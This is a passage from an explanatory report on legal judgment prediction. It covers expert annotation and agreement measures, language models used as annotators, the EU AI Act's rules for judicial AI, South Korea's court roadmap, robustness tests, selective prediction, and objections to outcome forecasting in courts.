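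The p-value of 0.164 understates the evidence, though. The gain on the test set was 2.95 points (p = 0.013), and combining the two sets of 25 gives a gain of about 2.8 points with a standard error of about 1.1, which would be significant. However, the validation cases are not a fully independent test, because the researchers also used the validation set to choose training settings.

If each case takes an hour, which is again a guess, two experts would need almost 200 hours to mark 97 cases. That is more than the undergraduates' total for *Gavel*, and the work requires people who know the Strasbourg court. A second expert is still worth adding, because marking more cases reduces the effect of chance differences between them but doesn't correct for one expert's personal view of what is relevant.

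### Saving the experts' time

Experts can save time by sorting short word lists or by using templates, which let lawyers apply one legal judgment to hundreds of invented cases. If that judgment is wrong or out of date, as with LJPCheck's bribery thresholds, the mistake appears in every case.

The court itself is another source of rationales. When Strasbourg judges discuss an allegation, they often refer back to numbered paragraphs of the facts. Chalkidis and colleagues automatically extracted these references for about 11,000 cases and called them "silver" rationales. The references cover 24 to 31% of the paragraphs, depending on the part of the dataset. They come from the people who decided the case and require no annotation, but a reference may only give background, and a court can rely on a fact without citing its paragraph.

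Less experienced annotators can also learn a narrow task. For VECHR, a law student read a book on vulnerability by the legal scholar Corina Heri and had a training session with Ichim. The student and Ichim then labelled 20 cases that Heri had already classified. Agreement among the three was 0.39. After discussing their differences, they labelled another 20, and agreement rose to 0.64. The samples are small and the second may have been easier, but the result suggests training helps. Xu and colleagues then divided 282 new cases between the two annotators, because the workload allowed only one annotation per case.

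Automatic scores are cheaper still, but they can rank models differently than an expert would. Nigam and colleagues compared a Llama 2 model before and after training on PredEx. Training raised the word overlap between the model's explanations and the reference explanations from 0.32 to 0.50, but an expert's average rating of the model on 50 cases fell slightly, from 3.06 to 2.84 out of 5.

High agreement can also be misleading when almost every answer is the same. For *LP-Eval* (2026), a law student and a research assistant with a law PhD rated statements of law written by language models. Most of their ratings were positive, and their agreement was 0.96 on Gwet's AC1, a measure designed for such uneven data. Suppose two people rate 100 statements. Both approve 96, and each rejects two that the other approves. Their AC1 is also 0.96, although they never agree that a statement is bad. Cohen's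 kappa for the same ratings would be slightly below zero. Agreement on the rejected items matters most when the goal is to find faulty test cases.

Researchers can also raise agreement by dropping annotators. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legal experts judged whether technical documents complied with AI regulation, with three experts per document. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.65. It rose to 0.79 after excluding one expert who tended to give low ratings and one who tended to give high ones. The increase shows that these two experts accounted for some of the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the other four were right.

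### Language models as annotators

For *Gavel*, GPT-5 extracted the listed items and the undergraduates corrected its work, because annotating from scratch took too long. Three people checked the ten longest summaries, and their agreement score was 83.6 out of 100. They all started from the same GPT-5 draft, so the score partly reflects GPT-5's output. Having one person annotate a few summaries without the draft would show how much the draft influenced the others.

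Replacing the humans entirely with language models is riskier. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) used three models from different companies to classify passages of privacy policies. All three gave the same answer 78.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.858, far above the 0.24 of the two Strasbourg experts. But the paper warns against treating this as agreement between experts, because the models probably share training data and may have the same weaknesses with legal text. It attributes the high agreement to clear instructions and a manageable task.

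The earlier comparisons with lawyers are less encouraging. DeepSeek's judgments about leaked phrases often differed from the law professor's, and the model judges ranked the advocates differently than the two law graduates did. Both comparisons were small, and newer models may do better.

For robustness work, it matters most whether the annotating model makes the same mistakes as the model under test. Suppose each is wrong in about 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases, and the annotator is right in 80% of the cases the tested model gets wrong. If the same stock phrase misleads both, the annotator may miss all of the tested model's errors, making the tested model appear reliable. None of these studies measured the overlap. Researchers could do so by adding a known shortcut, such as the sentence about the applicant's lawyer, to cases that experts have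 already marked. If the annotating model's labels changed, it would be unsuitable for testing that shortcut.

### Closed files and local knowledge

Experts who assess a forecast should see what was available before the decision, but court filings are hard to obtain. Medvedeva and McBride explain that some courts charge a fee or let people read records only in person, while others release only certain documents or only higher courts' files. However, the US Supreme Court publishes most filings, including the parties' briefs, and Denmark publishes its Supreme Court's cases together with the lower courts' decisions. Appealed cases are not a random sample, though, because many people who could appeal do not. A law firm could use its own submissions, subject to confidentiality and data protection, but other researchers could not easily check the results.

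Even with the files, an expert in one legal system cannot simply work in another. The guidelines in *From Dissonance to Insights* give the Pinto Act as an example of a national law worth marking. A Strasbourg specialist knows that Italians use this law to complain about slow court proceedings, but would not know the theft thresholds in Henan and Jilin.

It is less clear how far this applies to models. Malik and colleagues did not try Legal-BERT on Indian cases because its training texts came from the US and Europe, where the law is different. On PredEx, two models adapted to Indian law had macro-F1 scores of 75.4 and 74.1, below the 78.3 of RoBERTa, a general model. RoBERTa was the larger network, so the comparison doesn't show whether local training texts help. A team repeating the Strasbourg experiments in India could reuse the software but would need new annotators and guidelines.

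## What the EU AI Act and South Korea's court roadmap ask of such systems

Courts and their suppliers will soon need some of this expert-checked evidence. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that help judges, and South Korea's Supreme Court has included sentencing in its AI programme.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems, originally due to start on 2 August 2026, do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that would help suppliers comply were late. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those for courts, is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

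### Which judicial tools are high-risk

The Act allows AI in courts but sets strict conditions on selling systems for the uses it lists as high-risk. Point 8(a) of Annex III covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, if the result has legal effects for the parties.

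In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the European Commission reads this point as covering even a system that does only one of the two things, interpreting or applying. Article 6(3) exempts some high-risk uses in which the system does only narrow or preparatory work, or improves something a person has finished.

| Tool | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or an order for payment | High-risk |
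| Picks precedents to fit the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Suggests text for a decision, based on outcomes of similar cases | High-risk |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Checks a judge's draft for facts in the file that it leaves out | Exempt |
| Transcribes hearings or anonymises judgments | Not covered |
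| Assigns cases by workload and specialisation | Not covered |
| Helps a party or a party's lawyer | Not covered |

None of the Commission's examples is a system that only predicts who will win. If a supplier intended one for judges, it would almost certainly be high-risk, because the Commission requires only that a system assist the judge in a way that is relevant to the decision. This applies even to the classifiers in the earlier sections, which don't really apply the law.

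Much of the score of many Strasbourg models came from recognising inadmissible complaints. A national court might want to use such a model to sort incoming claims, but under the draft, the exemption for sorting does not cover a system that recommends whether a claim is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation.

The entry on case assignment is harder to defend. The Commission regards assignment as administrative work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, but Zambrano's study of French custody rulings, despite its weaknesses, gives some reason to think the choice of judge can affect the result.

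A private litigation-forecasting tool is outside point 8(a), because parties and their lawyers do not act on behalf of a court. A court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, but an expert hired by a party is not. The classification depends on the supplier's intended purpose, so the same network could be high-risk when sold to an employment court but not when sold to employees. The Act's robustness requirements would therefore not protect an employee who drops a good claim because of a leaky model.

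The draft guidelines could still change. The Commission published them in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), a post on its arbitration blog, welcomes the exclusion of lawyers' tools but objects that the draft counts arbitration institutions as decision-makers, although arbitrators make the decisions. Even the final guidelines won't be binding. The Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines* on general principles (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

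### Accuracy, robustness, data and oversight

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. The supplier must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings.

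Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override it.

These articles set no thresholds and do not require a model to be right for legally acceptable reasons. A supplier could report a macro-F1 of 81 on held-out cases and argue that this is appropriate. A critic could cite the word "robustness" in response, because a new court template changes the system's surroundings, and a model whose performance collapses when the paragraph numbers disappear is not resilient to that change.

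The data requirements may be the stronger argument. Most of the "no violation" labels in the Strasbourg training set belong to inadmissible complaints, so it would be hard to call the labels free of errors if the purpose were to predict the results of admissible ones. Facts written after the decision also look unsuitable as test data for a tool that a judge would consult before the hearing.

Checking a system for bias may require sensitive data, such as the ethnicity of the parties, which EU law normally restricts. The Act already let suppliers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The 2026 amendment extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to suppliers and users of other AI systems. The supplier of a private forecasting tool could then use such data to check for bias where strictly necessary,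 although point 8(a) does not require the check.

### South Korea's roadmap and the research behind it

The Supreme Court of Korea adopted its staged Judicial AI Roadmap in December 2025. The roadmap's declared tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing offenders' risk of reoffending. In *Governing adjudication with AI*, Choi and Oh (2026) reviewed the Korean research on judgment prediction to see what the court could build on.

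Choi and Oh found two largely separate literatures, one legal and one technical. No study in either was co-written by an engineer and a jurist, and no legal study evaluated a Korean model. This is a serious gap for robustness work, because in the projects described earlier, lawyers had to decide which words, edits and phrases were legally relevant. Choi is affiliated with the Korean Bar Association and Oh with a department of management information systems, so their own article comes close to the kind of collaboration they call for.

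Choi and Oh want engineers and jurists to build three constitutional values into the design from the start: judicial independence, the duty to give reasons, and the culpability principle, which ties punishment to the offender's personal blame. Before any deployment, they want courts to arrange controlled access to data and researchers to build simple, interpretable baseline models. They suggest explaining predictions with SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each feature contributed. These estimates also need to be checked, because integrated gradients, a method with the same aim, did little better than random words in one of Namazov's tests.

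Their other proposal is to split prediction in criminal cases into three stages: guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence. A model that predicts only a prison term gives the same answer, zero months, for someone the court acquitted and someone it convicted but did not punish. Separate stages distinguish these outcomes. They would also expose a problem in the Chinese data of Xiao and colleagues, which contain no acquittals, so a model cannot learn the first stage from them.

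The split also affects the tests, since the same edit may rightly change the prediction at one stage but not at another. Suppose a tester adds an earlier theft conviction to the file of a man accused of theft. In general, the prediction of guilt should stay the same, while the predicted sentence may rightly go up. Repaying stolen money after the arrest would normally leave the applicable provision unchanged but could shorten the sentence. A tester who checked only the final prison term could not tell whether the earlier conviction had affected the sentence or had made the model more certain of guilt.

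Assessing the risk of reoffending fits none of the three stages. The culpability principle concerns blame for what a person has done, not what they may do later. Before using such an assessment in sentencing, a court would have to decide how far the law allows future risk to affect the punishment. Otherwise nobody could say which changes in the prediction count as errors.

### Turning the requirements into tests

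Medvedeva and McBride end their survey of the field with a checklist for developers. Under this checklist, developers should name the user, define the purpose and the stage of proceedings, and check that the test data match what that user would have at that stage. They should then decide whether the system needs to explain its predictions, and consider the harm it could do to individuals and to the legal system.

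Users differ greatly in the documents they have and the explanations they need. Someone about to apply to the Strasbourg court has a one-sided account, often in their own country's language, and perhaps the national courts' judgments. A large law firm has its own written submissions. Medvedeva and McBride consider an explanation grounded in law essential for people without a lawyer, who could not otherwise make sense of a prediction. They consider it only desirable for lawyers, who should work out their own reasons anyway. Medvedeva and McBride knew of no system whose explanations were grounded in law, concerned future judgments and had passed a suitable check for soundness.

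The checklist covers the set-up of an experiment but includes no tests of a model's behaviour. A court or supplier could combine it with the methods from the earlier sections in the following procedure, illustrated here with a hypothetical tool that estimates an employee's chance of winning an unfair dismissal claim.

1. *Name the user and the stage.* An employee who has just lost a job needs the estimate before filing the claim. A judge preparing for the hearing would already have the employer's reply.
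2. *Use only inputs from that stage.* For the employee, this means the dismissal letter, the contract and the employee's own account. If only judgments are available, a leakage audit comes first, and the score is an upper limit.
3. *Try simple baselines.* One always predicts the most common result. Another receives only the type of claim and the name of the court. If this second model scores 68% and the full system 70%, the text of the case adds very little.
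4. *Run invariance and directional tests.* The employee's surname should not affect the estimate, but a missed filing deadline should. Lawyers have to approve each edit, and a language model has to answer the unedited version several times too.
5. *Report results over time.* The supplier trains on older cases, tests on each later year separately and repeats the tests after every relevant amendment.
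6. *Report results by group.* Suppose the tool is right in 80% of 1,000 cases. That could mean 84% for the 800 employees with a lawyer and 64% for the 200 without one, who have the most need of it.
7. *Set the limits beforehand.* The court or supplier writes down which results would stop the release. Article 9 of the Act similarly requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance.

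Steps 1 and 2 provide evidence on whether the data suit the purpose, and steps 4 and 5 provide evidence on robustness. The approval in step 4 will cost the most because expert review is expensive. A supplier can save some of that money by running the baselines first, since a system that barely beats them may not be worth testing further.

### Letting a model abstain

Selective prediction, in which a system declines to predict uncertain cases and passes them to a person, might also make human oversight easier. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* examines it on about 11,000 Strasbourg cases, using models that predict which of 14 provisions an applicant invoked or the court found violated.

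The simplest measure of confidence is the model's own probability. If a model gives a violation of Article 3 a probability of 0.92, its confidence in "violation" is 0.92, and if it gives 0.08, its confidence in "no violation" is also 0.92. The alternative, *Monte Carlo dropout*, runs the same case through the network many times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. The researchers used either the average probability or the amount of disagreement between the runs as the measure of confidence.

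The model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold raises coverage but usually also raises risk. To compare confidence measures, the researchers took every pair of one correct and one wrong prediction and calculated the share of pairs in which the wrong one had the higher confidence. A score of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

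The study tested 80 combinations of five pre-trained models, four training methods and four confidence measures on each of three tasks. Monte Carlo dropout consistently gave better confidence estimates than the model's own probability, though it takes more computing time. It also helped to penalize the model during training for being more confident about a case it got badly wrong than about one it got right or nearly right. This did not make the predictions noticeably less accurate. The largest model predicted best but was overconfident on the two tasks that involved violations.

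Legal models had more reliable confidence than plain BERT. Surprisingly, though, among the three legal models of the same size, reliability fell as the share of Strasbourg text in their pre-training rose. The most reliable was InCaseLawBERT, which was pre-trained on Indian and US cases and no Strasbourg judgments, but its predictions were the least accurate of all five models. The researchers suggest that the other models picked up spurious patterns from Strasbourg judgments during pre-training and could not easily unlearn them. This is a guess based on three models that also differ in other ways, and the researchers lacked the computing power to pre-train their own for a proper comparison.

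### Why a model can be confident in a shortcut

A model's confidence reflects how reliably its features predicted the outcome in the training data, whether or not a judge would accept them as reasons.

In the invented benchmark from the first section, a model that uses both the formatting pattern and the legally relevant facts is about 96% confident when the two agree and 75% confident when they conflict. Suppose the model answers only when it is at least 90% confident.

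| | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern holds | 70% | 4% |
| Pattern disappears | 50% | 25% |
| Pattern reverses | 30% | 75% |

While the pattern holds, abstention cuts the error rate from 10% to 4%. When the pattern reverses, three quarters of the answers are wrong, yet the model's confidence in every one of them is still 96%. A judge told to double-check only the uncertain cases would miss all of these errors.

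Monte Carlo dropout may not solve this. If the whole network has learned the same shortcut, most versions of it with units randomly switched off will give the same wrong answer. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* leaves the question open because it tested on later cases from the same court and did not deliberately break any known shortcut. A supplier could break one by adding the sentence about the applicant's lawyer to cases with a violation, then check whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

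In the example, coverage drops from 70% to 50% or 30% when the pattern changes. A court could therefore track how often its system abstains and investigate any sudden rise, without waiting for the judgments that would reveal the errors.

### Would a robust predictor be acceptable?

Some critics would object to prediction in court even if a system passed these tests. Medvedeva and McBride agree with Floris Bex and Henry Prakken (2021) that judges should not use outcome predictors to decide cases, or even to check whether a planned decision matches the prediction. Judges must decide independently and on the basis of law, and a prediction from past outcomes is not a legal reason. Medvedeva and McBride also worry that judges would lose skill, and that the law might stagnate because a model can learn only from past decisions.

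This goes further than the AI Act, which would allow such a system if it met the requirements for high-risk uses. The Act's preamble says that a human must make the final decision. But a judge who changes a draft because the system's output differs from it has still made the final decision, so this safeguard does not address the objection.

In *Judged in Advance* (2026), Christopher Markou, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, extends the criticism to tools for litigants. Drawing on the legal philosophers Hart, Fuller and Dworkin, he argues that law's authority depends on people acting first and a court later judging what they did and giving public reasons. When lawyers and clients use forecasts to choose cases, plan strategy and settle, the forecasts take effect before any judgment. Managing expectations then replaces giving reasons, and people lose some of the freedom to act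 first and be judged later. On this view, making the forecasts more robust would not help and might make matters worse, since people would rely more on forecasts that are usually right.

Those who want such tools for litigants can reply that clients have always asked lawyers about their chances. Suppose an employee with a £20,000 claim receives a settlement offer of £8,000. Leaving costs aside, a 30% chance of winning makes the claim worth £6,000 on average, so the offer is good. At 60%, the claim is worth £12,000 and the offer is poor. A sound forecast could help someone who cannot afford a lawyer make this choice. Robustness matters a great deal here, since a model that predicts 30% because of a shortcut could cost that person thousands of pounds.

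A lawyer's advice differs from a bare percentage, however. Medvedeva and McBride point out that lawyers seldom give a simple win-or-lose prediction. They explain that the law might change or that the court might not believe the client, and they can argue for a new interpretation. Suppose a hundred tenants could raise the same new argument, and a tool trained on old cases gives each a 10% chance. If all of them settle, no court considers the argument, and there is no ruling on it to change the next version's estimate. To help determine whether this happens often enough to outweigh the benefit to people without lawyers, researchers could check whether access to forecasts changes which disputes reach judgment.

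The objection has less force against models that researchers use to study courts. Researchers apply these models to decisions that judges have already made and explained, so no forecast comes before a judgment. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* does not advocate using its models in courts and describes them as a way to learn which patterns in the facts go with which provisions. A model built to find out whether a court treats some applicants worse than others would even need to pick up legally irrelevant influences, because the researcher is looking for them. But once researchers publish any of these models, litigants can use it to forecast judgments too.
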